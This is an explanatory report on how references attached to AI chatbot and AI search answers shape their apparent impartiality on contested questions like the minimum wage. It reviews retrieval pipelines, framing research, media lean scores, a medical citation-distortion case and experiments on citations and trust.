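# How source citations affect the apparent neutrality of AI answers on contested questions

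## How an AI answer comes to carry sources

AI chatbots and AI search services often attach references to their answers, such as numbered links, newspaper names or lists of studies. They do this for simple factual questions, such as the height of a mountain, and for contested questions, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Informed people disagree on contested questions because of values, disputed evidence or both. Researchers have begun to ask whether references make answers to these questions look more impartial than they are. Readers may trust a text more simply because it has references, and the choice of references may favour one side even when each one is accurate.

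In the United States the audience for political answers from chatbots is still fairly small. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults from October 2026, about half of American adults used chatbots for something, but only 8% said they were using them for information on that year's elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Of that 8%, 71% wanted to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, according to a local news summary of the survey, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). References presumably matter a good deal for that purpose. Anchor Change's newsletter post *Voters are using AI to fact check* gives a higher figure for Britain, one adult in five around the Scottish election, but that figure includes AI search as well as chatbots, so it isn't directly comparable with Pew's.

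### From question to linked answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. The model alone has no access to the web, so a company that wants answers with links connects it to a search tool. The system then produces the answer in steps, which OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for software developers, describes.

The model first determines whether to search. In OpenAI's current set-up, that usually depends on the question, and models don't always search when they could. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers that search-enabled models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity gave to real users in March and April 2025. The logs recorded no web page visits for 15.6% of the answers. Those models are now old, so the share may well have changed.

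If the model does search, it writes one or more queries, and different wordings, such as "minimum wage job losses" and "minimum wage effects on employment", can bring back different documents. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) cites earlier studies of ordinary search engines in which the political tilt of the results varied with the tilt of the query. Some systems skip the query-writing step. In the simplest mode that Microsoft's *Web search* describes, the user's question goes straight to the search tool and the answer draws on whatever ranks highest.

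The tool returns a source pool, the set of results that the model could cite for that answer. Each result is typically a title, an address and a short excerpt. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, built a test system that follows the format of widely used search tools and uses the first 40 words of each article as the excerpt. Developers can narrow the pool in advance. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 websites to allow, or up to 100 to block, and its sample code for a medical question blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. A reader who sees only the finished answer would not know that such a list existed.

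The model may then open some of the pages and look for passages in them. A reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, can also refine its searches as it reads. Finally, the model writes the answer, and the system attaches links, each with a page's address and title and the link's position in the answer.

AI answers often leave out many of the documents they could have cited, a narrowing called source selection. OpenAI notes that the complete list of pages a model consulted is often longer than the list it cites. Strauss and colleagues found that Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. When Hagar gave six models from 2026 the same ten results, OpenAI's models cited about three of them on average and Anthropic's cited six or seven.

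A model can also give references without any of these steps. A model with no search tool will usually name some studies of the minimum wage if asked. It composes the author, year and title from patterns in its training text, so the reference may be correct, slightly wrong or made up, and there are no search results to check. Answers that use search may also include references from memory. Strauss and colleagues found that 7% of the links from OpenAI's GPT-4o models were missing from the search logs. They suggest that either OpenAI had trimmed the logs or the model had supplied the links from memory. They also found that some numbered citations in answers from Google's models, and less often Perplexity's, led to no source.

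A system can also add sources after the model has written the whole answer. A separate step looks for a document that matches each sentence and attaches a link. The link may be good for checking the sentence, but it doesn't show where the sentence came from. On a contested question, the search will mostly find documents that agree with the finished sentence, so if the answer favors one side, its sources will tend to favor that side too and appear to confirm the answer. On the screen, these links look the same as links the model found before writing.

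### Four questions about a citation

Does the document exist? Does it support the sentence? Is it reliable? And why did the system cite this document rather than another?

A reader can usually check whether a cited document exists by clicking the link. Checking whether it supports the answer's claim takes some reading, and researchers have ways of measuring this at scale. Judging whether it is reliable takes some knowledge of the publisher or of the methods behind a study. The reader can start each of these checks from the citation itself, but to judge the selection of sources, the reader would have to know about documents that the answer doesn't mention.

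In an invented example, two people ask an AI system whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment. Both answers begin with the remark that economists disagree and then cite three documents, which are also invented for this example.

| Answer A cites | Answer B cites |
|---|---|
| A university study of restaurants on either side of a state border, which found no measurable fall in jobs after one state raised its minimum | A university study of payroll records, which found that employers cut the hours of their lowest-paid staff after a rise |
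| A government report, for its estimate of how many workers would earn more | The same government report, for its estimate of how many jobs would disappear |
| A newspaper story about a city where employment grew after a rise | A newspaper story about a restaurant chain that replaced cashiers with touch screens |

Suppose all of these documents exist, were produced by competent people, and say what the answers credit to them. Someone who checked every link in either answer would find nothing wrong. Yet a reader of answer A would probably conclude that job losses are mostly a theoretical worry, and a reader of answer B that they are well documented. Both answers cite the government report correctly, but each leaves out the half that the other uses.

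A single one-sided list of sources is weak evidence of bias, however. If a pool of ten documents has five that point to job losses and five that don't, a system that picks three at random will pick all three from the same side one time in six. A researcher needs many answers to distinguish bias from chance.

The researcher also needs to know what was in the pool. If eight of the ten documents found no losses, three documents drawn at random would all come from that side 47% of the time, and the lean would then come from the search results, not from the model's choice among them. The lean might not even be a fault if most of the good studies find no losses. Anyone who calls a set of citations skewed is comparing it with some baseline mix of sources, and people can reasonably disagree about what that mix should be. It could be equal numbers from each side, the mix in the search results, or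 the mix among the best studies.

Yang examined more than 366,000 citations that AI search systems produced in the spring of 2025, and found that the systems rarely cited low-quality news outlets but that their news citations leaned left. Citation counts alone can't explain the lean. It could come from the model's preferences, from what the search tool offered, or from a tendency of higher-quality outlets to sit left of centre on the scale used to measure political leaning.

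### Framing and perceived neutrality

Communication researchers call what answers A and B do "framing". Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defines it as selecting parts of reality, as the writer perceives it, and making them "more salient" in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what causes it, how to judge it or what to do about it. Salient means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Answer B presents lost work as the problem, while answer A is mainly about pay.

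Entman lists sources of information among the things that carry a frame, along with keywords, stock phrases and stereotyped images. He argues that what a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which subjects chose between responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When a programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% of subjects chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. Both descriptions were accurate. The experiment varied wording, not references, so it shows that accurate statements can push people in opposite directions, but not whether a reference list can do the same. Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence a reader who already thinks about the subject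 in other terms.

Entman also argues that reporters can follow the rules of objective reporting and still produce a story whose dominant frame keeps most of the audience from a balanced assessment. He thinks a few opposing facts scattered through the text don't fix this, because the average inattentive reader won't build a rival interpretation from them. He was writing about news decades before chatbots, but the opening line in both A and B about economists who disagree looks a lot like one of those scattered facts.

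Perceived neutrality is the extent to which readers judge an answer to be impartial, and researchers measure it by asking them. To measure how balanced the answer is, researchers have to examine its claims and sources, and the two results can differ. Someone who reads only answer A sees a polite opening and citations to a university, a government report and a newspaper, and might rate it as highly neutral. The same person might lower the rating after seeing answer B, but few users ever see a second answer.

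### Lean scores

Researchers who study source selection across thousands of answers need a quick way to label sources. Most use a lean score, a number that places an outlet or website on a left-right scale. These scores come from several producers, who measure rather different things.

AllSides, an American company, bases its ratings on how people perceive an outlet. Its scale runs from −6 on the left to +6 on the right. In one method, six to nine trained reviewers from the left, centre and right read an outlet's recent work and each scores it. AllSides averages the scores within each political group and then averages the three results, so that an extra reviewer on one side doesn't skew the rating. In another method, ordinary Americans rate articles after the company has removed all branding. AllSides rates Reuters at −0.8, which is inside the centre band but close to its left edge.

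These scores can change a lot. AllSides (2026) describes a review of The Bulwark, a political news and opinion site, in which six reviewers read 15 headlines and 7 articles from late 2025. The rating moved from Lean Right, a band that starts at +1, to −3.57, on the left side of the scale. A study that still used the old rating would count every citation of The Bulwark as a citation of a right-leaning source.

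Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that also rates outlets, looks more at what an outlet stands for. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* sets out a scale from −10 to +10 with four weighted parts: economic positions (35%), social positions (35%), balance in news stories (15%) and bias in opinion pieces (15%). In its own worked example an outlet scores −2.5, −7.5, −5 and 0 on these parts, which gives

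0.35 × (−2.5) + 0.35 × (−7.5) + 0.15 × (−5) + 0.15 × 0 = −4.25,

or "Left-Center". Seventy percent of the score therefore rests on the outlet's politics, and only 15% on whether its news stories give both sides. Reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories, and the primary editor has the last word. The site gives factual reporting a separate score, and it concedes that no accepted scientific formula for political bias exists.

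Audience-based scores ignore a website's content. Yang uses scores built by matching more than 1.5 million Twitter users to their voter registration records and comparing which websites Democrats and Republicans shared. A site that mostly Democrats share scores near −1, and one that mostly Republicans share scores near +1. Yang labels anything below −0.33 left-leaning and anything above 0.33 right-leaning. The method covers some 129,000 websites, far more than a panel could read, and its results agree well with the ratings from AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check. But a site could score as left-leaning only because Democrats share it more, even if its articles don't lean left.

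All of these scores describe an outlet or a website, not the individual document an answer cites. This is a serious limit in the minimum-wage example. Answers A and B cite the same government report, and both newspaper stories could have come from the same paper. If the two universities' websites also had similar scores, a count based on lean scores would show no difference between the answers.

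## Why references look impartial, and how accurate ones can mislead

In both invented answers about the minimum wage, the writer attributes almost every claim to someone else. Journalists and scientists also write this way, and in the 1970s sociologists began to ask what writers gain by it.

### Quoting and citing as a defense

Reporters work to deadlines, risk libel suits and expect reprimands from their superiors when a story causes trouble. Tuchman (1972), in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, argues that they protect themselves by claiming to be objective. A reporter asked why a story included one fact and not another can only appeal to "news judgment", which is harder to defend than a procedure such as quoting other people. Reporters who quote others can say that the opinions in the story belong to the people quoted. Tuchman calls this kind of objectivity a strategic ritual, and asks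 whether other professions use the word "objectivity" in the same way.

The defense is incomplete because the reporter chose whom to quote. A quotation shows that somebody holds an opinion, not that the whole story is fair. Tuchman's argument is also about why reporters quote, so it doesn't show whether quoting convinces readers.

Some news organizations have begun to promote transparency as a replacement for objectivity, according to *Watching the Watchdogs* (Keith Norambuena, Farina and colleagues, 2023). This can mean linking to primary sources or embedding original documents in a story, and an AI answer with numbered links looks much the same.

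The sociologist Nigel Gilbert made a similar argument about science in "Referencing as Persuasion" (1977). A scientist with true and important results still has to convince colleagues of this. *Citation and Social Behavior* (Institute for Scientific Information, 1989) quotes a passage in which Gilbert described references as "aids which increase a paper's power to persuade". He expected authors to cite papers that their audience already respects, sometimes even when those papers have little to do with the subject.

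There is some evidence that reference lists are a poor record of where a text came from. Nicolaisen's *Citation Analysis*, a review of citation theories, describes a study of 15 papers on the history of genetics. The papers contained 216 references, but the biologists Michael and Barbara MacRoberts estimated that they needed at least 719 to cover the work that had influenced them. Authors also cite work that hardly influenced them. In a survey covering roughly 17,000 references, which the researchers describe on Social Science Space, authors said that more than half had had little or no influence on them. Some AI systems add links after writing an answer, and this practice is therefore less new than it sounds.

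Persuasion needn't be dishonest, though. When 26 researchers explained the references in their own recent articles, persuasiveness was their most common motive, but Nicolaisen passes on a warning that they probably meant only that they were building a case. A language model's references could affect a reader in the same way as a scientist's, whatever motives the model may or may not have.

### Why readers might go along

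*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) uses two ideas about readers that recur in research on AI answers.

One explanation is social proof, the psychologist Robert Cialdini's principle that people are more likely to do something if they see others doing it. Ding and colleagues apply this to chatbots by treating a citation as a sign that an outside source endorses the answer. This stretches the idea a little, because a newspaper cited in an answer about the minimum wage hasn't endorsed that answer, though the reader may feel that it has.

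A better description may come from the information scientist Blaise Cronin, who calls an approving citation an appeal to "disembodied authority" in *The Role and Significance of Citations in Scientific Communication* (1984). The difference matters for experiments because five references should impress readers more than one if they respond to social proof, but one reference to a famous university might be enough if they respond to authority.

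The other idea comes from the philosopher Annette Baier. As Ding and colleagues read her, to trust someone is to monitor them less. A customer who trusts a mechanic leaves the car and goes home. Citations let readers monitor an answer, so Ding and colleagues predict that the chance to check raises trust, and that people who actually check trust the answer less. These predictions are compatible. Customers may well prefer a garage with a window onto the workshop, and the ones who watch through it all afternoon are probably those who already had doubts.

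A correlation between checking sources and low trust would still be hard to interpret. Doubt may make people click, or they may click out of curiosity, find a poor source and then begin to doubt. Researchers could separate these explanations by telling a random half of readers to open the links, but not by only recording who clicked.

Keith Norambuena and colleagues distinguish between working through a text's argument and taking a shortcut by relying on outward signs such as the author's credentials. They also cite research in which people analyzed a message more carefully when such signs made it look doubtful. A reference list could be one of these signs, so a respectable-looking one may give readers less reason to look closely.

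All of this concerns trust, which isn't the same as perceived neutrality. Someone can trust an answer and still think it takes a side.

### A medical belief built on selective citation

The second way an answer can mislead is through its selection of sources, and the best-documented case comes from medicine. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, patients' muscle fibers produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein injures the fibers. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied how this belief had spread. He searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for every English-language paper that made a statement about it. He found 242 papers, connected by 675 citations, and classified each citation as supportive, neutral or critical.

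Ten of the papers mattered most, because they had original data on the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it. The supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten, compared with the 40% they would have received if all ten had been cited equally often. On average, each supportive paper was cited about 50 times and each critical paper about twice.

Better quality doesn't seem to explain this. Greenberg found major weaknesses in the four supportive papers, which didn't report how many fibers were affected and used tests that couldn't properly distinguish β amyloid from the protein it is made from. Three of the neglected papers came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients. They found no affected fibers in 28 patients and five or fewer in the other seven, although a typical tissue sample contains thousands. The laboratories' reputation doesn't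 explain it either, because the group behind the four supportive papers also wrote two of the neglected ones.

Greenberg then simulated a literature without the bias. Wherever a paper had made a supportive statement, he added citations to the critical papers with equivalent content that existed at the time. In the real network, ten papers ranked as authorities by a standard measure, and all ten supported the claim. In the simulated network, five of the six critical papers also became authorities.

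He found other distortions besides leaving papers out. The table lists the main ones. The last column is an inference from his definitions, not part of his study.

| Distortion | What authors did | Would opening the cited paper reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation bias | Ignored papers that conflicted with the claim | No |
| Amplification | Cited reviews and other papers with no data of their own on the claim | Partly: the paper does make the claim |
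| Citation diversion | Cited a paper but changed its meaning | Yes |
| Citation transmutation | Turned a hypothesis into a fact by citing it | Yes, with careful reading |
| Dead end citation | Cited a paper that didn't address the claim | Yes |
| Back door invention | Cited short abstracts as if they were peer-reviewed papers | Yes |

Some of these were fairly blatant. Three papers cited one study as confirmation, although it had found no β amyloid or related protein in three of its five patients and only a "few fibres" with it in the other two. Of 37 citations for the related claim that the protein builds up before other damage appears, 9 led to papers that didn't mention the timing. Amplification did more to spread the belief. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while critical ones reached only 21. In the network, 95% of the citation chains ran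 through four review articles from a single research group.

This could have happened without anyone planning it. Greenberg points out that researchers who get a negative result have little more to write about, and that many later authors may not have known about the critical papers because no review article mentioned them. An AI system could inherit the same problem. Greenberg measured authority from the pattern of links between papers, and he notes that many search engines find authoritative web pages in the same way. A search tool that ranks documents like this might well return a lopsided set of sources before the model chooses among them.

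Greenberg's study is limited to a single belief, and he ran no experiments to test whether it is true. He judged the meaning of the statements himself, and a colleague checked 17% of the papers. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern for surgery to remove tumors that have spread to the lungs. In a network of 72 studies, one that questioned whether the operation works received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* uses a related method on claims about food and water, counting the citation chains that end in a document that either gives no source for the claim or doesn't contain it. None of these studies shows how common the problem is across science.

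### What a reader can infer from six citations

Suppose that of twenty equally good studies of minimum wage rises, ten found job losses and ten found none. An AI answer cites six of them, five that found losses and one that didn't. All six links work, and the answer reports each study's findings accurately. A reader who counts the citations will conclude that studies finding job losses outnumber the others five to one, when the two groups are the same size.

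Some statistical training helps only a little. A more careful reader might treat the six studies as a random sample from a large literature, and start with no idea what share of it found losses. If every share is equally likely at the start, the best estimate after seeing the citations is

(5 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 75%,

and the reader should be about 94% sure that most studies found losses. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the six are a random sample, and nothing in the answer says how the system chose them.

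If a second answer leaned the same way, chance would be an unlikely explanation. Six studies drawn at random from this pool would split five to one or more unevenly about 14% of the time, but two independent draws would both lean that far in the same direction only about 1% of the time.

The single study on the other side may make the answer more misleading. A reader might be suspicious if all six citations pointed to job losses, but one exception among them makes the answer appear to have considered both sides.

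### When an even split misleads

So far the studies have been equally good. Suppose instead that ten of the twenty are strong and ten are weak, and that eight of the strong studies and two of the weak ones found job losses. The other ten didn't, so the pool still contains ten studies on each side.

The weight of the evidence now depends on how much a weak study is worth. If a strong study counts as 1 and a weak one as *w*, the share of the evidence that points to job losses is

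(8 + 2*w*) / (10 + 10*w*).

An answer that cites three studies from each side implies a share of 50%, and one that cites five and one implies 83%.

| Worth of a weak study | Share pointing to losses | Error of the three-three answer | Error of the five-one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a strong one | 50% | 0 points | 33 points |
| A quarter of a strong one | 68% | 18 points | 15 points |
| Nothing | 80% | 30 points | 3 points |

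If weak studies should count for nothing, the five-one answer looks biased but is nearly right, while the even one makes a fairly settled question look evenly split. If weak studies should count a quarter as much as strong ones, the two answers are about equally wrong. If the strong studies had mostly found no losses, the five-one answer would be far worse than the even one, because the true share of studies finding losses would be 20% with weak studies counted for nothing.

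Somebody therefore has to decide which studies are strong. Experts often disagree about that on contested questions, so audits of AI systems run into disputes over the right baseline. Counting studies also ignores the size of an effect, so a study that found a tiny loss of jobs counts the same here as one that found a huge loss.

### The case for references

An answer without references also relies on selected evidence, but the reader can't see what was selected. If answer A had cited nothing, nobody could have discovered that its confident claim about jobs rested largely on evidence from restaurants along one state border. On this view, references make part of the selection problem visible rather than causing it.

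Librarians and sociologists have long defended citation in these terms. In 1945 the librarian William Postell described a citation as a link in the chain of evidence, with the source given so clearly that anyone could verify the statement. The sociologist Robert Merton wrote that references guide readers to sources they may want to check. Even a one-sided list of references can lead readers to the other side, because a good study usually discusses earlier work that disagrees with it. A reader of answer A who opened the government report would find its estimate of lost jobs as well as its estimate of higher pay.

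Nicolaisen goes further and argues that references are a sign of honesty, because they are riskier for dishonest authors than for honest ones. He borrows the idea from biology, where a signal can be reliable if faking it does the faker more harm than good. A long reference list gives critics many places to attack. Editors, referees and the cited authors know the literature and can expose anyone who misrepresents it. The theory allows for some cheating, as long as it is rare enough that readers gain on average by trusting references.

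He also reviews three tests that count against the idea that scientists cite mainly to borrow prestige:

- Harriet Zuckerman pointed out that only 6.3% of 10.6 million citations went to documents cited at least ten times in five years, when authors in search of authority should have concentrated on well-known papers.
- Howard White found that authors cite people at every level of reputation, with a slight preference for the less famous.
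- Henk Moed and Eugene Garfield found that papers with shorter reference lists cite proportionally fewer authoritative documents, which suggests that authors drop those first when they have to be selective.

These results are a problem for the stronger versions of Gilbert's argument. But they don't rule out one-sided selection, because an author could cite both obscure and famous people and still choose only those who agree. Greenberg's case also shows that following links doesn't always lead to the other side, since no review article mentioned the critical papers.

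Expert readers can miss false references too. Cronin recalls that the psychologist Cyril Burt approved a 1951 bibliography listing publications that didn't exist. The journalist Oliver Gillie was still asking why in 1980.

Most people who ask a chatbot about the minimum wage aren't experts, and they usually read the answer alone, with no referee. Few open the links. Nicolaisen's argument is therefore weaker for AI answers than for journal articles, because exposure is less likely and an extra link takes the system almost no effort to add. But a researcher or journalist can also collect thousands of answers and check their references. Checking the answers would be much harder without references, and a company that sells an AI system has a reputation to lose.

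### What experiments could show

These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about what readers will do.

| Account | What experiments should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation as a defense | Readers rate the same text as more neutral when it credits its claims to others | No change in perceived neutrality |
| Social proof | References raise trust, and more references raise it further | One reference works as well as five |
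| Trust as not checking | Readers who open links trust the answer less, even when the links are good | Readers who check trust it as much as those who don't |
| One-sided selection | Different sets of accurate references change what readers believe about the evidence | Readers reach the same view from either set |
| Accountability | Relevant references raise trust more than irrelevant ones, and readers with working links judge answers more accurately | Irrelevant references work equally well, or links don't improve judgment |

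An experiment on one-sided selection could use the two minimum-wage answers with few changes. Each reader would see one answer, chosen at random, rate its neutrality, and then estimate what share of all studies had found job losses. If both groups rated their answer as highly neutral but gave very different estimates, accurate references would have misled at least one group.

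## Experiments on whether references raise trust

In two experiments from spring 2024, people rated AI answers with and without references. References raised trust slightly in both experiments.

### Numbers in brackets

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a chatbot ten questions on any subject. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed a web address when the participant moved the mouse over it. After each answer, participants rated their trust on a slider from 1 to 10.

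The answers were written without these sources. The researchers searched Google for pages that matched the finished answer and attached the top results, much as some AI systems add links after writing. For some participants, they instead attached irrelevant links from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After the researchers adjusted for age, education, politics and other traits, citations raised trust by 0.39 points. Most participants never looked at a web address, so much of this gain apparently came from just seeing a number in brackets.

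Answers with five citation numbers were rated only 0.07 points higher than answers with one. That difference could easily be chance, which counts against social proof as an explanation. Still, ratings were already high, and the data are compatible with a gain of about a quarter of a point from the extra citations.

Answers to political questions scored 0.31 points higher for trust than other answers, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. Ding and colleagues suggest that people phrase political questions to fit what they already believe, and then trust an answer that agrees. This comparison includes answers with and without citations, and the paper doesn't report whether citations raised trust more on political questions. GPT-4 decided which questions were political, and these could include purely factual ones. The result is therefore weak evidence about contested questions.

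### How many people look at the links

Participants moved the mouse over a citation in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or 9.77%. Over ten questions, 42% of the participants who saw citations did this at least once. The share was higher with five citations (59 of 101 participants) than with one (24 of 96). Moving the mouse over a citation doesn't show that a participant read the source, and some of the difference may be accidental, since the mouse is more likely to cross one of five citations than a single one.

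People describe themselves as more careful than this. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots, and 94.7% said they checked answers some of the time. Both figures can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten still checks some of the time. The most common method was to look for more information online, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was less common. In interviews for the same study, one participant admitted skipping the links when in a rush. Another said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research".

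*The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) cites a July 2025 Pew Research Center analysis in which Google users clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. These figures exclude clicks on the summary's own sources. Google may show summaries mainly for questions that need less follow-up, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

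Even people who look at the sources may not ask how the system chose them. *Who says that's true?*, an account of a study of chatbot users from the Technion, an Israeli university, reports that people were often satisfied with a familiar website name and that almost none asked the chatbot why it had chosen those sources.

### Do random citations work as well?

Ding and colleagues say in their abstract that citations increased trust even when they were random. The evidence for this is weak. Random citations scored 0.27 points below valid ones, which would put them about 0.13 points above no citations according to the regression, or about 0.26 according to the raw averages. Ding and colleagues don't report a test of this difference. They do compare random citations that participants had checked, which averaged 7.55, with no citations, which averaged 7.73, and the difference isn't significant.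 But the participants who checked may have been suspicious to begin with.

The gap between valid and random citations is also odd. Participants could tell the two apart only by moving the mouse over a citation number, which they did for fewer than one answer in ten. If the whole gap came from those answers, an irrelevant link must have lowered an answer's rating by about 2.7 points. The average for checked random citations would then have been roughly 5.5, but it was 7.55. Participants who found an irrelevant link might also have rated later answers lower, but Ding and colleagues looked for this and found no such drop.

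A simpler explanation is that the 87 people who got random citations happened to be stricter raters than the 110 who got valid ones. The published statistics understate the likelihood of such a chance difference because they treat some 3,040 ratings as if each came from a different person. Each participant gave about ten ratings, and someone who rates one answer generously tends to rate the others generously too.

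There is a standard correction. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of *r*, and each person gives ten, then the standard error (the typical size of a chance error in the estimate) should be

√(1 + 9*r*)

times as large as the published one. The paper doesn't report *r*, but the other experiment from 2024 gives an idea of its size.

### The same text with and without links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed Google's AI answers to 4,927 American adults, who roughly matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers to the same nine queries. Five were policy disputes that earlier research had found to be highly polarizing:

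- whether more gun control leads to more or less crime
- whether universal healthcare would be good or bad for Americans' health
- whether immigration takes jobs from citizens or creates them
- whether more civilian oversight of the police leads to more or less crime
- whether higher taxes on the wealthy would raise or lower tax revenue.

The other four were about policies against inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and the harm from climate change.

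One group of 785 people saw the answers with Google's clickable references, and another group of 814 saw the same text without them. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that each answer was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings. They also asked whether participants would share the answer with a friend.

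References raised trust by 0.091 points and willingness to share by 0.121. The gain in trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so knowing whether someone saw references would barely help predict their rating. Using different colors to highlight claims with weak or strong support had a larger effect, lowering trust by 0.157.

In their main analysis, Li and Aral also treat each person's nine ratings as independent, and they find a gain in trust of 4.5 standard errors. They also ran a check that doesn't need this assumption, randomly reassigning participants to groups 500 times on a computer and counting how often chance alone produced an effect as large as the observed one. This happened 3.0% of the time for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Those p-values correspond to about two standard errors, so the true standard errors are about twice the published ones, which implies a correlation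 of roughly 0.4 between two ratings by the same person.

The table applies this to Ding and colleagues' results. By convention, an effect counts as significant if it is at least about two standard errors from zero.

| Correlation between one person's ratings | Gain from citations | Penalty for random citations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, as in the published analysis | 4.3 standard errors | 3.1 standard errors |
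| 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

The gain in trust from citations barely holds up, and the penalty for random ones probably doesn't. The correlation may have been lower in this experiment, because participants chose ten different things to ask about. Two quite different experiments found a gain, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. In Li and Aral's data, it could be from about 0.01 to 0.17 points.

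### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Their test of this was fairly mild. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one spoiled reference, which was a broken link in five answers and a working link to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the reference group saw three of these seven answers with the spoiled link.

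Trust changed by −0.021 points (standard error 0.014) when one link was bad. Li and Aral also ran a dummy comparison in the group without references, where the two versions were identical, and got −0.012. So one bad link made no detectable difference, and a drop of more than about 0.05 points is unlikely. Any other references in the answer were unchanged, so the experiment can't show what would happen if every reference were bad.

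Google's answer about fighting inflation mistakenly recommended higher government spending and lower tax rates, which are remedies for *deflation*. It cited an article whose title, "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation", revealed the mistake. Participants who saw references still trusted this answer significantly more than those who didn't.

References made participants spend about six more seconds on each page, mostly on the first few answers, and click 0.3 more times. The click count covers every click on the page, including those on the rating questions, so it doesn't show how many people opened a link. Participants whose first answer happened to have a spoiled reference trusted it no less than the others did.

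### Contested topics and perceived bias

The gain was significant for only three of the nine queries: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police, and inflation. It wasn't significant for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Of the five polarizing policy disputes, only police oversight showed a clear effect.

References may also have raised trust on the other six queries, because each query had only about 800 ratings per group, too few to detect such a small gain reliably. If references raised trust by exactly 0.091 points on every query, about three of the nine results would come out significant, and three did. However, Li and Aral found that the effect on trust varied between queries by more than chance would explain (p = 0.03 after correction for multiple tests), so references probably raise trust more on some topics than on others. Readers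 who already have firm views on gun control may take little notice of a reference list, but nine queries are too few to establish a pattern.

References raised trust significantly more among Democrats than among Republicans. They also raised it more among people without a college degree and people who had never worked in technology.

The bias rating is the most relevant of the five to perceived neutrality, and it was the least consistent with the other four. Li and Aral measured this consistency with factor loadings, which are close to 1 when a rating moves with the common trust score and close to 0 when it doesn't. The loading for bias was between 0.415 and 0.563, depending on the query, while the loading for accuracy never fell below 0.91. The square of a loading is the share of a rating's variation that the common score explains, which is 17% to 32% for bias and at least 83% for accuracy.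 Participants' judgments of bias were therefore largely separate from their judgments of accuracy.

Because the trust score averages five ratings, a gain of 0.091 doesn't show whether the bias rating changed. All five ratings could have risen by 0.091, the other four could have risen by 0.114 with no change in bias, or only the bias rating could have improved, by 0.455. Li and Aral's main results don't report the five ratings separately. Aral and colleagues repeat the finding in 2026 for trust as a whole, without a figure for bias. Ding and colleagues asked a single question about trust and none about bias. Neither experiment reports an effect on perceived neutrality, though they are often the first evidence people cite to argue that references make AI answers look impartial.

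### Later experiments

The largest later experiment found less evidence that references raise trust. Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users a phone screenshot of one chatbot exchange, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The answer was correct in half of the conditions and wrong in the rest. Some screenshots had source icons below the answer, others had various signs of the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither.

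Source icons did reasonably well compared with some of the confidence signs, but ratings of accuracy and trust often didn't differ from those for answers with no sign. All the effects were small, and they disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

This does not necessarily refute the earlier finding. The reported statistics imply that only about 1,040 people saw either source icons alone or no sign, so the experiment would probably have missed a gain as small as Li and Aral's. Participants also saw the icons in a screenshot and couldn't click them. Nor is it surprising that the effect disappeared once people were told whether the answer was right, because they no longer needed references as a clue. On contested questions, people usually aren't told which answer is right, so a first impression may last longer.

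Participants were also poor at recognizing mistakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the accuracy of correct answers 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63, even though the wrong ones included advice to water a snake plant every day. References could help people recognize such mistakes, and some experiments suggest that they do.

In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested clickable sources on general factual questions. According to *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), the sources made people more likely to rely on correct answers and less likely to rely on wrong ones. Warren and colleagues add that the sources made people more confident, and that checking them reduced misplaced reliance but did not eliminate it. The 2026 paper reports a similar result from its own experiments, in which citations showed the steps of a data analysis instead of linking to web pages.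 Compared with no explanation, these citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

These results support the view that references make answers accountable, but they come from tasks with a right answer, where checking a good source can expose a wrong claim. No claim in the minimum-wage example was wrong, so the same checking would have helped much less.

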